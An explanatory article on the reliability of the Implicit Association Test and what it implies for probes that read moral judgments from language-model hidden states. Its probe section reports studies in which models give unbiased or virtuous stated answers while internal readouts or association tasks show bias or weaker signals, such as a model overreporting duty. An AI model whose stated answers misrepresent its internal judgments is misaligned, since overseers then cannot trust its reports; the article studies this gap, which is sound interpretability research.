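# How reliable the Implicit Association Test is, and what that asks of probes that read moral judgments from language models

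## The test, its score and what reliability means

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is a timed sorting task from social psychology. A person sorts words and pictures into categories using two computer keys, and a researcher uses the speed of the key presses to infer how strongly that person associates, say, White or Black faces with pleasant words. Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the test in 1998. By 2021, researchers had used it in more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles, according to *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021).

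The test infers an attitude without asking the person to report it. A self-report scale is a questionnaire that asks for the attitude outright, and the two often disagree. Visitors to a demonstration website at Yale completed about 1.2 million IATs between October 1998 and May 2002. They could state their own preference before the test, and afterwards the site described their result as a "strong", "medium", "slight" or "little or no" association. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, analysed nine months of these data. With the scoring method of the time, test and self-report correlated .69 for the choice between George Bush and Al Gore, but only .29 for race attitudes and .11 for age attitudes. Many visitors who had just reported no racial preference will have read that they showed one.

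Psychologists have not settled whether to rely on an indirect measure or on what people report about themselves when the two differ. Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, argue that asking people is most often the better option, though in a later reply they limited this conclusion to the measures and research questions they had reviewed. Researchers who study language models now face the same choice when a moral judgment read from a model's internal activity differs from the verdict the model writes. In both fields, the choice depends partly on whether the indirect score would come out the same if someone repeated the test.

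### The seven blocks

A race attitude IAT uses four categories (White faces, Black faces, pleasant words, unpleasant words) but only two keys, one on each side of the keyboard. Each trial shows one face or one word, and the person presses the key for its category as fast as possible. The standard form has 190 trials in seven blocks.

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key | Counts towards the score |
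|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces | no |
| 2 | 20 | pleasant words | unpleasant words | no |
| 3 | 20 | White faces, pleasant words | Black faces, unpleasant words | yes |
| 4 | 40 | White faces, pleasant words | Black faces, unpleasant words | yes |
| 5 | 30 | Black faces | White faces | no |
| 6 | 20 | Black faces, pleasant words | White faces, unpleasant words | yes |
| 7 | 40 | Black faces, pleasant words | White faces, unpleasant words | yes |

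Half of the participants usually see the pairings in the opposite order, so that practice does not favour one pairing across the group. Faces and words strictly alternate in the combined blocks (3, 4, 6 and 7). If a participant presses the wrong key, the clock keeps running until they press the right one, so a mistake lengthens the response time used in the score.

The test is based on the idea that people find it easier to sort two categories with the same key if they already associate them. Someone who sorts faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do gets a score in the direction of a preference for White people. The score is relative, so it could result from positive associations with White faces, negative associations with Black faces, or both, and the response times cannot separate these cases.

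### From key presses to a D score

The test's standard score is the D score, which Greenwald and colleagues proposed in 2003. It is the difference in mean response time between the two combined tasks, divided by the person's own standard deviation. A raw difference in milliseconds would make a poor score because slow people tend to show bigger differences in any timed comparison.

Suppose a person averages 780 milliseconds (ms) when White faces and pleasant words share a key, and 900 ms when Black faces and pleasant words do. All these response times together have a standard deviation of 300 ms. Then

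D = (900 − 780) / 300 = 0.40.

Someone who takes 50% longer on every response would average 1,170 and 1,350 ms, with a standard deviation of 450 ms. The raw difference grows from 120 to 180 ms, but D stays at 0.40.

The standard algorithm makes this division twice, once for the short blocks (3 and 6) and once for the long ones (4 and 7), and averages the two quotients. If the numbers above came from the long blocks and the short blocks gave 0.30, the person's D score would be 0.35. Researchers originally discarded the short blocks as practice, but the 2003 analyses showed that including them improves the score. Before computing anything, the researcher drops responses slower than 10 seconds and excludes anyone who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 ms, because people that fast are generally pressing keys without caring which.

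The standard deviation in the denominator is calculated across both blocks of a pair together, so it includes the difference between their mean response times. When the blocks have equally many trials, the square of this standard deviation is close to the variance within the blocks plus a quarter of the squared difference. In the example, 90,000 is about 86,400 plus 3,600. D therefore can't go beyond 2 in either direction, even for a person whose response times hardly vary within a block.

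### What "implicit" means

Greenwald and colleagues advise against taking "implicit" in the test's name to mean that it uncovers attitudes people do not know they have. Psychologists have used the word both for measures that approach their object indirectly and for mental processes that run automatically or outside awareness, and the 2021 article recommends keeping it for the measures. One reason comes from memory research, where methodologists argued in the early 1990s that indirect measures do not capture only unconscious processing, nor direct measures only conscious processing. The other reason is that researchers can easily agree on whether a task asks for an attitude directly, but have much more trouble agreeing on how automatic a response was. So a person who knows they prefer one group, and would say so, can still have an implicit score. In experiments, people have predicted their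 own IAT scores quite accurately.

Corneille and Hütter (2020), in *Implicit?*, doubt that the field can keep to this definition. In 1995 Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, who brought the term into research on attitudes, used it for traces of past experience that introspection fails to identify. In 2017 they equated "implicit" with "indirect" and denied that indirect means unconscious, but admitted that they occasionally slip back into the older usage. Other authors use the word to mean "automatic" or "associative". Corneille and Hütter would drop it from attitude research altogether, and they add that a definition based only on procedure contributes nothing to a theory of the mind. That is a real drawback for anyone who wants such a theory, but it matters less for reliability, because a researcher can check whether an indirect score repeats without knowing which mental process produced it.

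### True score and error

A D score of 0.40 is one number from five to ten minutes of key presses. On another run the same person might get 0.15 or 0.60. Classical test theory, the usual account of such variation, starts from a single equation:

observed score = true score + error.

"True" has a modest meaning here. The true score is the average that a person would reach over endless repetitions of the test, and it need not be the truth about their attitude. Error is whatever pushes one result away from that average: a lapse of attention, a slip of the finger, a lucky run of easy faces. If errors have nothing to do with true scores, the two variances add up across a group of people, and reliability is the share that belongs to true scores:

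reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers estimate this share from how closely repeated runs of the test agree. Suppose everyone keeps the same true score across two runs, and the errors are independent and equally large on average. The two sets of scores then have only the true scores in common, so their covariance equals the variance of true scores. Dividing that covariance by the variance of observed scores gives the correlation between the runs, which is the ratio above. A correlation of .70 between two such runs therefore means a reliability of .70.

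This ratio depends on the people in the sample as well as on the test. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.20 on the D scale, a mixed group whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 gives a reliability of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.04), or about .69. In a more uniform group, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the same test with the same errors has a reliability of only 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.04), or .36, because people differ less. A reliability figure is therefore hard to use without a description of the group, and it may not hold in another population.

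The kind of repetition matters too, because it decides what counts as error. Imagine that a person takes the test on a day when the news has put them in an unusual frame of mind. An observed score then has at least three parts:

observed score = stable part + part that belongs to the day + momentary noise.

If the researcher compares one half of that day's trials with the other half, the day's influence is present in both and counts as true score. If the researcher instead compares the test with one taken a month later, that influence differs between the two and counts as error. The first comparison measures internal consistency, how far the parts of one test taken in one sitting agree with each other, which researchers often express as Cronbach's alpha. The second measures test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on the same test on two occasions. Someone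 who quotes "the" reliability of the IAT is using one of these measures without saying which. The averages for the IAT are about .80 within a sitting and about .50 across sittings, figures that Greenwald and colleagues take from the review *Implicit Social Cognition* (2020).

### Reliable and wrong

A score is valid if it measures what its user takes it to measure, and it can be highly reliable without being valid.

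Users of the IAT read a D score of zero as no preference and a positive score as a preference for White people. If some feature of the task added 0.20 to everyone's score, the differences between people would not change, and neither would the correlations between halves of the test or between sittings. But a person with no preference would score around 0.20 at each sitting, and averaging a hundred sittings would not remove the error.

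Psychologists disagree about whether a score of zero on the race IAT means no preference, and measuring the test's reliability can't settle the question. Hart Blanton and colleagues claimed in 2015 that the point of no preference lies about half a standard deviation above zero, so that the test overstates the share of people with a preference for White people by about 30%. Greenwald and colleagues answer with a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 respondents. It uses a theory of how a person's associations (of oneself with a group, of the group with good or bad, and of oneself with good or bad) fit together. If zero means no difference in association, the theory predicts that a certain regression line passes through the origin. The line missed it by only 0.005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.038. This is decent evidence for the standard zero point, but it is only as strong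 as the theory behind the prediction.

A test's reliability limits its validity. Random error correlates with nothing, so it weakens every correlation between the score and other measures. A test cannot be expected to correlate with any outcome more highly than the square root of its reliability, which is .80 for a reliability of .64. A weak correlation between an IAT and a questionnaire can therefore mean that they measure different attitudes, or that they measure the same attitude with a lot of random error.

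### Hidden states, probes and stated answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token, and the model's next word depends on the hidden state at the last token. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model may continue with "justified" or "wrong". The verdict the model writes is its stated answer.

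A probe works on the hidden state instead. To build one, a researcher collects texts with known labels, for instance acts that people judged wrong and acts that they judged acceptable. For each text the researcher records the hidden state at a chosen layer and word position, and then fits a simple formula that predicts the label from those numbers. In a linear probe the formula is a weighted sum,

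readout = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where the h's are the numbers in the hidden state and the fitting supplies the weights w and the constant b. The model itself stays unchanged throughout. Researchers keep the formula this simple for a reason that *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) spells out: a more complicated probe might learn to work out the answer by itself, when the question was whether the hidden state already contained it in plain form.

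Suppose a probe gives the medicine sentence 0.70 on a scale from 0 (acceptable) to 1 (wrong), while the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.40 and "justified" 0.60. The model's stated answer is "justified", but the probe's readout leans towards "wrong". The probe-output gap is the difference between the readout and the model's probability of "wrong" on the same scale, 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared readouts of motives from inside Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, with the model's own ratings. The model had to rate the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague's billing fraud, and both measurements were taken at the position where the rating would appear. The scale put texts that state a motive outright at 1 and texts that state its opposite at 0. When the doctor went to the authorities, the readout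 for a sense of duty was 0.66 and the model's own rating was 1.26. For self-interest and intent to harm, the readout and rating did not differ detectably. The study measured motives rather than moral verdicts, but it shows why both numbers are useful. If we had only a low rating for malice, we couldn't tell whether the signal was weak inside the model or was lost on the way to the answer.

The comparison with implicit and explicit attitudes comes from how developers train language models. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likens training on human values to an upbringing that teaches people egalitarian answers to questionnaires but leaves their older associations in place. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of ambiguous questions about social groups, but in one response to a word-sorting task modelled on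 the IAT, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same split between explicit tests and word association in models trained this way.

The word "implicit" remains ambiguous when the IAT is adapted for language models. Bai and colleagues describe implicit bias in people as unconscious, an inference the IAT's own developers now warn against. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) is more careful. It advises readers to treat scores from its version of the test as explicit semantic associations, because a model that sorts words in a prompt has no response times to compare. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, see growing support for the view that even people's IAT scores reflect regularities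 in their surroundings, such as which words often appear together, more than hidden personal convictions.

Unlike all these tests, a probe reads the model's hidden state instead of the text it writes. A probe also has to be trained on labels, which the IAT does not, and its output reflects the idea of "wrong" held by whoever chose them. It is an implicit measure only in the thin sense that it gives an indirect number, which sometimes contradicts the model's direct answer. Whether the contradiction would appear again in a second measurement is also a question of reliability. Running the same text through the same model twice gives essentially the same hidden state, so a second measurement has to use a new combination of wording, context and trained probe.

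## Checking agreement within one sitting

With a ten-item questionnaire, a researcher can check whether people who score high on one item also score high on the others. The IAT has no items that can be scored separately. A single response time of 742 ms doesn't indicate a preference, because a D score needs response times from both combined tasks. To estimate internal consistency, the researcher first has to divide the trials into parts that each yield a score.

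The smallest part of an IAT that can be scored is one trial from each combined task, and its score is the difference between the two response times. A standard IAT has 60 trials per combined task, so it yields 60 of these scores, but Greenwald and colleagues note that researchers almost never use them. Researchers usually split the test into two halves, compute a score from each half for every person, and correlate the two sets of scores.

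### Five ways to make two halves

Greenwald and colleagues describe five common splits, in order of the precision they expect, lowest first:

1. By block: the short blocks (3 and 6) against the long blocks (4 and 7).
2. Odd-even: the odd-numbered trials against the even-numbered ones.
3. Random: a random half of the trials in each combined task against the rest.
4. Random within categories: a random half of the White faces, of the Black faces, of the pleasant words and of the unpleasant words in each combined task, against the rest.
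5. Balanced within categories: each category cut in half so that neither half has more than its share of early or late trials.

Splitting by block is convenient because the standard algorithm already computes both quotients. But people are still getting used to the key assignment in the short blocks, so the two parts differ in how much practice people have had as well as in length.

An odd-even split gives both halves of the IAT the same mix of early and late trials, but because faces and words alternate, one half contains only faces and the other only words. The correlation then measures how well sorting faces agrees with sorting words, rather than how well the whole test would agree with a repetition of itself. Greenwald and colleagues consider all three of the remaining splits quite satisfactory.

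### Correcting for half a test

A half has fewer trials than the full test, so its score is noisier, and the correlation between halves is too low as an estimate for the whole. The correction follows from the definition of reliability. Suppose each half has true-score variance T and error variance E, so that the halves correlate r = T / (T + E). In the sum of the two halves, every true score doubles, which makes its variance 4T. The errors are independent, so their variances only add up, to 2E. The reliability of the full test is therefore 4T / (4T + 2E), or

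reliability of the full test = 2r / (1 + r).

Psychologists call this the Spearman-Brown formula. If the halves correlate .67, the full test has an estimated reliability of 1.34 / 1.67, or .80. The formula suits the split by block less well, because the short blocks hold only 40 of the 120 scored trials.

### How much the split matters

In *Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability*, Pronk, Molenaar and colleagues (2021) split the same data in several ways. The data came from 31 people who took an IAT about ethnicity. All the figures below include the half-test correction.

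| Split used by Pronk and colleagues | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|
| first half of each block against second half | .68 |
| the same, within each category | .75 |
| odd against even trials | .76 |
| random halves, average of 10,000 splits | .82 |
| random halves within each category, average of 10,000 splits | .83 |
| odd against even trials within each category | .89 |

Every row uses the same people and key presses. Keeping faces and words in proportion raised the odd-even estimate from .76 to .89, so the fault in the plain odd-even split is serious. But the .89 may be a little high by chance. It was higher than about 95% of the random splits, and 95% of those splits gave estimates between .73 and .90. With a sample this small, a researcher who makes only one split could report almost any figure in that range.

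Averaging many random splits removes this element of luck. Kahveci, Bathke and Blechert (2024), in *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations*, tested the method on simulated data, where they could compare each estimate with the actual correlation between two measurements of the same simulated people. Random splits that balanced the stimuli across the halves showed no systematic error and performed better than odd-even splits or unbalanced random splits. The simulation imitated a task in which people pull or push a joystick in response to pictures, so it supports the method for timed tasks in general more than for the IAT in particular. A stable average takes about 5,400 splits for a sample of 30 people and about 1,100 for a sample of 120.

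Pronk and colleagues instead recommended drawing two full-length sets of trials at random from each person's data, allowing the same trial to appear more than once. They did so because the half-test correction assumes that a test score is a simple sum of trial scores, which a D score is not. Full-length sets need no correction for length. For the ethnicity IAT, the two sets correlated .86, compared with .82 for random halves. But Kahveci and colleagues found that this method strongly overestimates reliability because the same trial can land in both sets.

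The overestimate can be calculated for a simple average. Both sets contain the error of the original trials, and redrawing adds about as much again to each. If the test's reliability is r, the two sets correlate at about 1 / (2 − r). Scores made of pure noise would then appear to have a reliability of .50, and a test with a reliability of .82 would appear to have .85, nearly the figure Pronk and colleagues obtained. The overlap between the sets can therefore explain most of the difference, and the average of balanced random halves is the better estimate.

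### Cronbach's alpha

A researcher can also cut the test into more than two parts. Cronbach's alpha summarises how far k parts agree:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the parts' variances / variance of the total).

If the parts are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances, and alpha is zero. The more the parts rise and fall together across people, the larger the variance of the total. For example, if four parts each have a variance of 1 and correlate .50 with one another, their total has a variance of 4 + 12 × .50 = 10, so alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = .80.

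The same formula shows how little information one trial carries. When the test is divided into 60 parts of two trials each, an alpha of .80 requires an average correlation of only about .06 between parts. The IAT score is fairly consistent because it combines many key presses, each of which is a very unreliable measure by itself.

Williams and Steele (2016), in *The Reliability of Child-Friendly Race-Attitude Implicit Association Tests*, assigned trials to four parts in rotation, with the fifth trial going back to part 1. Each part had 30 trials and its own D score, and alpha was .75 for adults. Their pictures appeared in random order, but a standard IAT alternates faces and words. The same procedure there would repeat the fault of the odd-even split by putting only faces in parts 1 and 3 and only words in parts 2 and 4.

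Kahveci and colleagues advise against ever using alpha for timed tasks. Alpha requires a complete set of comparable parts from every participant, but researchers who use response times routinely drop slow trials and errors. Some put the dropped trials back to compute alpha, and so report the reliability of a score they did not use. Others average the response times for each picture and treat the averages as items, even if one average contains five responses and another only one. In 89 comparisons from real timed tasks, the split-half estimate averaged .08 higher than alpha. The largest disagreement with a published figure was an alpha of .41 where balanced random halves gave .72. These objections matter less when alpha is computed from four large parts, because each part still has a full D score if a few trials are missing, but balanced random halves are still the safer choice.

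### Figures for the IAT and other indirect measures

A meta-analysis in *Implicit Social Cognition* found 257 estimates of the IAT's internal consistency, which averaged .80. By a common convention, good reliability starts at .80, so the IAT just about qualifies. The Brief IAT, a shortened version, averaged .79 across 61 estimates.

Most other indirect measures are less reliable than the IAT. In evaluative priming, people judge words as good or bad right after seeing a picture, such as a Black or White face, and researchers measure how the picture changes the speed of the judgment. Its reliability averages .53 across 21 estimates. The go/no-go association task, a relative of the IAT, averages .66. The main exception is the affect misattribution procedure, in which people rate an unfamiliar symbol shown just after a picture. It averages .81.

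Individual studies vary widely around these averages. For race IATs with adults, Williams and Steele found published alphas from .55 to .88. In *Implicit Attitude Measures*, Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji (2001) tested 93 students at four sessions and obtained a mean alpha of .78 for the IAT. A version that required answers within a narrow time window had a mean alpha of only .63, and evaluative priming with a similar window had .64.

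The IAT's alpha in that study also fell with each session, from .88 in the first to .68 in the fourth. Williams and Steele saw a smaller drop between two tests on the same day, from .76 to .67 in six-year-olds and from .85 to .77 in nine-year-olds, while adults barely changed. They suspect that the children were tired. It may also matter that people's first IAT tends to give a more extreme score than later ones. If scores bunch together with experience while the errors stay as large, reliability falls. An alpha from people who have never taken the test may overstate the test's reliability for people who have.

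### What subtraction does to reliability

Cunningham and colleagues found that the response times for each pairing were very reliable on their own, but the difference between them was much less reliable.

This happens with any difference between two strongly correlated scores. Someone who sorts quickly under one pairing usually sorts quickly under the other, so general speed accounts for much of the variation in both averages. Subtracting one average from the other removes that variation, but the errors in the two averages are independent, so their variances add.

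Suppose that average response times have a standard deviation of 150 ms across people under each pairing, with a reliability of .95 and a correlation of .75 between pairings. Each average has a variance of 22,500, and 5% of that, 1,125, is error. The difference has an error variance of 2,250. But its total variance is only 2 × 22,500 × (1 − 0.75) = 11,250, because the shared part has gone. Error now makes up 20% of the variance instead of 5%. When the two parts vary equally, the general rule is

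reliability of the difference = (mean reliability of the parts − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation),

which here gives (0.95 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = .80.

Small changes in the parts have large effects on this figure:

| Reliability of each part | Correlation between parts | Reliability of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| .95 | .75 | .80 |
| .90 | .75 | .60 |
| .95 | .90 | .50 |
| .95 | .95 | 0 |

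D also divides the difference by the person's own standard deviation, so the rule is only a guide to the reliability of D scores. Still, it explains why researchers who analyse the difference should not quote the reliability of the average response times. Kahveci and colleagues found several studies that did this. Average response times nearly always have reliabilities above .90, and a reader could mistake such a figure for evidence that an unreliable difference score is reliable. The rule also applies to the probe-output gap, which is a difference between two scores.

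Subtraction is still justified. The average response time under one pairing is a very reliable measure of how fast someone presses keys, but that doesn't help a researcher study attitudes.

### What else makes trials agree

A high alpha shows that people in the sample differ in some consistent way, but not necessarily in their attitudes. Their scores may differ because of how they handle the procedure, whatever the test is about. Psychologists call this method-specific variance.

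Block order is a simple example. People tend to show a somewhat stronger association for the pairing they meet first, and test designers lengthened block 5 from 20 to 30 trials to reduce this effect. In the mixed group with a reliability of .69, the standard deviation is 0.30 for true scores and 0.20 for errors. Suppose block order adds 0.10 to the D scores of half this group and subtracts 0.10 from the rest. This increases the variance by 0.01, and because block order affects every part of the test alike, the increase counts as agreement. Internal consistency rises to 0.10 / 0.14, or .71, although the scores now measure attitudes less well.

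Skill at switching between tasks can have the same effect. Someone who associates White faces with pleasant words can sort nearly everything by one rule when the two share a key, with good things on the left and bad things on the right. Under the opposite pairing, they have to notice whether each item is a face or a word and switch rules between trials. A person who finds this hard will slow down more, and get a higher D score, than someone with the same attitude who switches easily. Mierke and Klauer (2003) developed this explanation in *Method-Specific Variance in the Implicit Association Test*.

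*Measuring Task-Switching Ability in the Implicit Association Test* used a control task that keeps the IAT's procedure but doesn't measure any particular attitude or trait. Scores on this task were stable and had good internal consistency. They were also associated with conventional scores on an anxiety IAT, even though the two tests should have shared only their procedure. Using D scores reduced this shared variance. *Implicit Social Cognition* likewise says the D score is less contaminated by general speed, block order and differences in mental control, though some contamination remains.

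Sorting by one rule, a shortcut known as recoding, works only because each pairing lasts a whole block. In *Minimizing Method-Specific Variance in the IAT*, Teige-Mocigemba, Klauer and Rothermund (2008) therefore built a version without separate blocks for the two pairings. Their three tests, on flowers and insects, geometric shapes, and task switching, each still produced an effect, though a smaller one, and people's scores on them did not correlate, as one would hope for unrelated subjects. *Implicit Social Cognition* reports an average internal consistency of .69 for another variant designed to prevent recoding, compared with .80 for the standard IAT. This fits the suspicion that recoding contributes to the standard test's internal consistency, but the .69 averages only four estimates.

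The choice of faces and words is less of a worry. Both halves of a test use the same ones, so a quirk in them could also make the halves agree. But Greenwald and colleagues cite an analysis by Wolsiefer and others that found the choice of stimuli mattered less for the IAT than for other indirect measures and hardly changed individual scores.

### The limits of a single run

Every split compares trials from the same few minutes, so the day's influence still counts as true score. Neighbouring response times also tend to be similar, because people speed up with practice or slow down with fatigue. Kahveci and colleagues warn that this could inflate all the estimates they compared, including their preferred one.

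The difference can be large even within one sitting. Williams and Steele had adults take a second race IAT after about six minutes of other tasks. The two runs had alphas of .75 and .74, so their scores should have correlated about .74 if everything consistent in the first run had carried over to the second, but they correlated only .33. Attitudes towards race are unlikely to have shifted much in six minutes. However, some people got the pairings in a different order the second time, and others may have found a new way of doing the task. Influences like these can make the trials in one run agree with each other but be absent from the next run, so an alpha of .80 does not show that a person would get a similar score on another day.

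## Repeating the test, and how self-report scales compare

A retest study directly checks whether scores stay similar from one day to another. The result depends on the test, but also on how long the researcher waits before repeating it and which participants return.

### Planning the second session

People who retake a test after a few minutes may still be tired from the first run or remember their answers. Over a year, some may change their minds, which would lower the correlation between their scores even if the test were reliable. Most of the studies below waited one to three weeks, which is long enough for moods to change, but few people will have changed their views about race or about themselves in that time.

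Many participants never return for the second session. Natoli and Rodriguez (2024), in *A new performance-based measure of personality functioning impairment*, tested American students online. In one of their samples, 320 students completed the first session and 78 the second, but only 48 had usable data from both. Those who dropped out had described themselves as more disinhibited than those who stayed. When unusual people drop out, the rest differ less from one another, which lowers the correlation between sessions even if the test's errors are no larger.

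A small sample also leaves a wide margin of error. *Are we capturing individual differences?* (Pennington, Birch-Hurst and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of a test with a true reliability of .60. In samples of 148 people, the 95% confidence interval ran from .48 to .69 on average. Natoli and Rodriguez's interval, based on 48 students, ran from .29 to .66.

The order of the two pairings also matters. In *Implicit and Explicit Measurement of Work-Related Age Attitudes and Age Stereotypes*, Kleissner and Jahn (2020) gave 50 students an IAT about younger and older workers twice, about a week apart. Students who started with younger workers and positive words on the same key scored 0.17 higher than the others in the first session and 0.39 higher in the second. The two sessions correlated .50. If every student kept the same order, as the design suggests, block order produced about a third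 of the covariance between the sessions, and the correlation among students with the same order was only about .41. Reassigning the order at random for the second session would instead lower the correlation, because it would add a difference between sessions unrelated to attitudes.

### Correlation and absolute agreement

A correlation shows whether people keep their positions relative to one another. It does not change if everyone's score drops by the same amount. A researcher who needs the scores themselves to repeat can use an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, which also counts a shift between sessions as disagreement:

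agreement = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance).

Suppose D scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 in each session, so their variance is 0.09, and half of that variance is error. The two sessions then correlate .50. If everyone scores 0.30 lower the second time, the correlation is still .50, but the shift adds 0.30² / 2 = 0.045 to the variance, so agreement falls to 0.045 / 0.135, or .33. A shift of 0.09 would lower agreement only to .48.

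Pennington and colleagues tested people twice on a task where they judge how many discs another person can see. Participants were about 100 milliseconds faster at the second session, and the task had a rank correlation of .69 but an absolute agreement of only .60. For the race IAT in the same study, the two figures were closer, at .51 and .49, because the average D score hardly changed.

### The first IAT is often more extreme

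IAT scores can shift between sessions because people's first score tends to be further from zero than later ones. Greenwald and colleagues note that psychologists do not fully understand why. Beginners may be slow in the combined blocks, especially with the pairing they find harder, which would widen the difference between the two pairings.

If all scores shrank towards zero by the same proportion on a second IAT, the retest correlation would not change. The shrinkage is a bigger problem for studies of bias training, because a researcher who tests people before and after a course may credit the course with a fall in the average score that came only from taking the IAT a second time. Greenwald and colleagues recommend either including a control group that takes both tests without the course, or giving everyone a practice IAT beforehand, which can be about a different subject.

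The effect doesn't appear in every sample. Average scores barely changed for Pennington and colleagues (0.37 and 0.36) or for Kleissner and Jahn (0.34 and 0.35). But Atzeni, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-faceted approach to the study of the relationship between self-esteem...*, gave Italian students a self-esteem IAT twice, about a week apart, and the average fell by 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.17) among the 90 who took it both times.

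### How well IAT scores repeat

The meta-analysis in *Implicit Social Cognition* gives an average retest correlation of .50 for the IAT, from 58 estimates. This is higher than the correlation for most other indirect measures.

| Measure | Internal consistency | Retest correlation | Retest estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-letter effect (liking for one's own initials) | .66 | .56 | 24 |
| Affect misattribution procedure | .81 | .52 | 7 |
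| IAT | .80 | .50 | 58 |
| Go/no-go association task | .66 | .48 | 5 |
| Brief IAT | .79 | .43 | 32 |
| Evaluative priming | .53 | .26 | 16 |
| IAT with a single target category | .76 | .25 | 7 |
| Approach-avoidance task | .62 | .10 | 4 |

Internal consistency predicts the retest correlation poorly. The single-category IAT has a higher internal consistency than the name-letter effect, but its retest correlation is less than half as large. The averages in the two columns come from different sets of studies, which may explain some of the mismatch. But a large gap can also appear within one sample, as with Kleissner and Jahn's IAT, which had a split-half reliability of .89 and a retest correlation of .50. The retest correlation was .57 among the 37 students who returned after exactly one week.

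The IAT's retest correlations vary a lot between studies. *Brand Discrimination*, an article about an indirect measure for brands, cites a 2007 review in which they ranged from .32 to .69, with a median of .56. It also cites a study that gave 39 people six IATs about alcohol, one week apart, and found correlations from .27 to .70, with a median of .40. With so few people, a test whose true retest correlation is .40 could easily give anything from .10 to .64, so the six IATs may not differ much in reliability. Researchers also lower the correlation when they use fewer trials to save time, as Greenwald and colleagues note many internet studies do.

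The correlation between two IAT scores doesn't seem to fall as the interval between tests grows. Greenwald and colleagues report that, in the data behind the .50, the longest intervals gave correlations similar to those from intervals of zero to two days. The 2007 review also found no link with the interval. These comparisons are between studies that used different tests and people, so they could miss a modest decline. But they suggest that most of the disagreement between two IAT scores is already present within days, whether it comes from noise or short-lived changes in the person.

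### Four sessions with the same students

To follow the same people over several intervals, Cunningham and colleagues invited 99 students at Ohio State University to four sessions, each two weeks after the last. They excluded three students who came only once and three who made errors on most trials, which left 93. At every session, each student completed three indirect measures of attitudes towards Black and White people:

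- a standard IAT;
- an IAT in which each answer had to come between 225 and 675 ms after the face or word appeared;
- evaluative priming with a similar time window.

All three used the same 12 faces and the same words. The students also filled in the Modern Racism Scale, rating from 1 to 6 how much they agreed with statements about Black Americans.

Four sessions make six pairs, so each measure has six retest correlations. These average .32 for the IAT, .24 for the IAT with a time window, .25 for priming and .80 for the Modern Racism Scale. The three indirect measures average .27.

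The IAT's six correlations between sessions range from .16 to .50. In a sample of 93, chance alone could produce most of that spread. The correlations average .33 for sessions two weeks apart and .38 for sessions four weeks apart, so they do not fall steadily as the gap grows. The only six-week correlation is .16, but it involves the fourth session, where the IAT's internal consistency was also lowest.

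Several features of the study may have kept the IAT's figure below the usual .50. The D score did not exist yet, so each score was a raw difference in milliseconds, based on 50 trials per pairing. The students also did two similar tasks at each session and were well practiced by the end. The standard deviation of their IAT scores shrank from 221 ms in the first session to 91 ms in the fourth.

### What the .46 means

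Cunningham and colleagues also give a stability of .46 for the IAT, and a reader could easily mistake this for a retest correlation. They considered the raw correlations too low because random error had weakened them, so they used a statistical model to take the error out. They divided each indirect measure into three parts at each session. Whatever the parts did not share within a session, the model treated as error or as a peculiarity of one part. It split the rest into a permanent component, present at all four sessions, and a temporary one that belonged to a single session. Stability is then

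permanent variance / (permanent variance + temporary variance).

The .46 means that a little under half of the consistent variance at one session, which excludes error, was permanent. A retest correlation is a share of all the variance, including error.

The permanent share of the IAT's consistent variance can be roughly converted into a retest correlation, and vice versa. If 78% of the variance in a single IAT is consistent (its mean alpha in this study) and 46% of that is permanent, two sessions should correlate at about .78 × .46 = .36, close to the observed .32. The meta-analytic averages of .50 for retest correlation and .80 for internal consistency imply that about 63% (.50 / .80) of the IAT's consistent variance usually carries over to another occasion. The IAT was therefore less stable than average in this study, even after correcting for measurement error.

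The conversion works badly for priming. Priming's estimated stability in the model was .68 and its mean alpha was .64, so scores from two sessions should correlate at about .44, but the actual average was .25. The finding that priming was the most stable of the three indirect measures is therefore somewhat doubtful.

Cunningham and colleagues also took the square root of each stability figure, which estimates the correlation between the permanent attitude and the consistent part of one session's score. For the IAT this is .68. A researcher could therefore take .32, .46 or .68 from the article as "the stability of the IAT", although all three come from the same students.

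Replication Index's *No Discriminant Validity of Implicit and Explicit Prejudice Measures* (2019) reanalysed the correlations with a different model. It concluded that the students' attitudes were stable and unaffected by context, and that all the measures, including the questionnaire, had low validity. The raw correlations do not depend on the choice of model, so they are safer to compare with other studies.

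### Questionnaires given to the same people

In Cunningham and colleagues' study, scores on the Modern Racism Scale were far more consistent across repeated tests than IAT scores. But the two also differed in content, since the IAT compares reactions to faces and the scale records opinions about social and political claims. Gawronski (2019), in *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism*, warns that such a mismatch makes it hard to tell whether results differ because one measure is indirect and the other direct, or because they cover different subjects. He had made the same mistake in an earlier study, which compared responses to faces with how much people agreed with statements about cultural differences.

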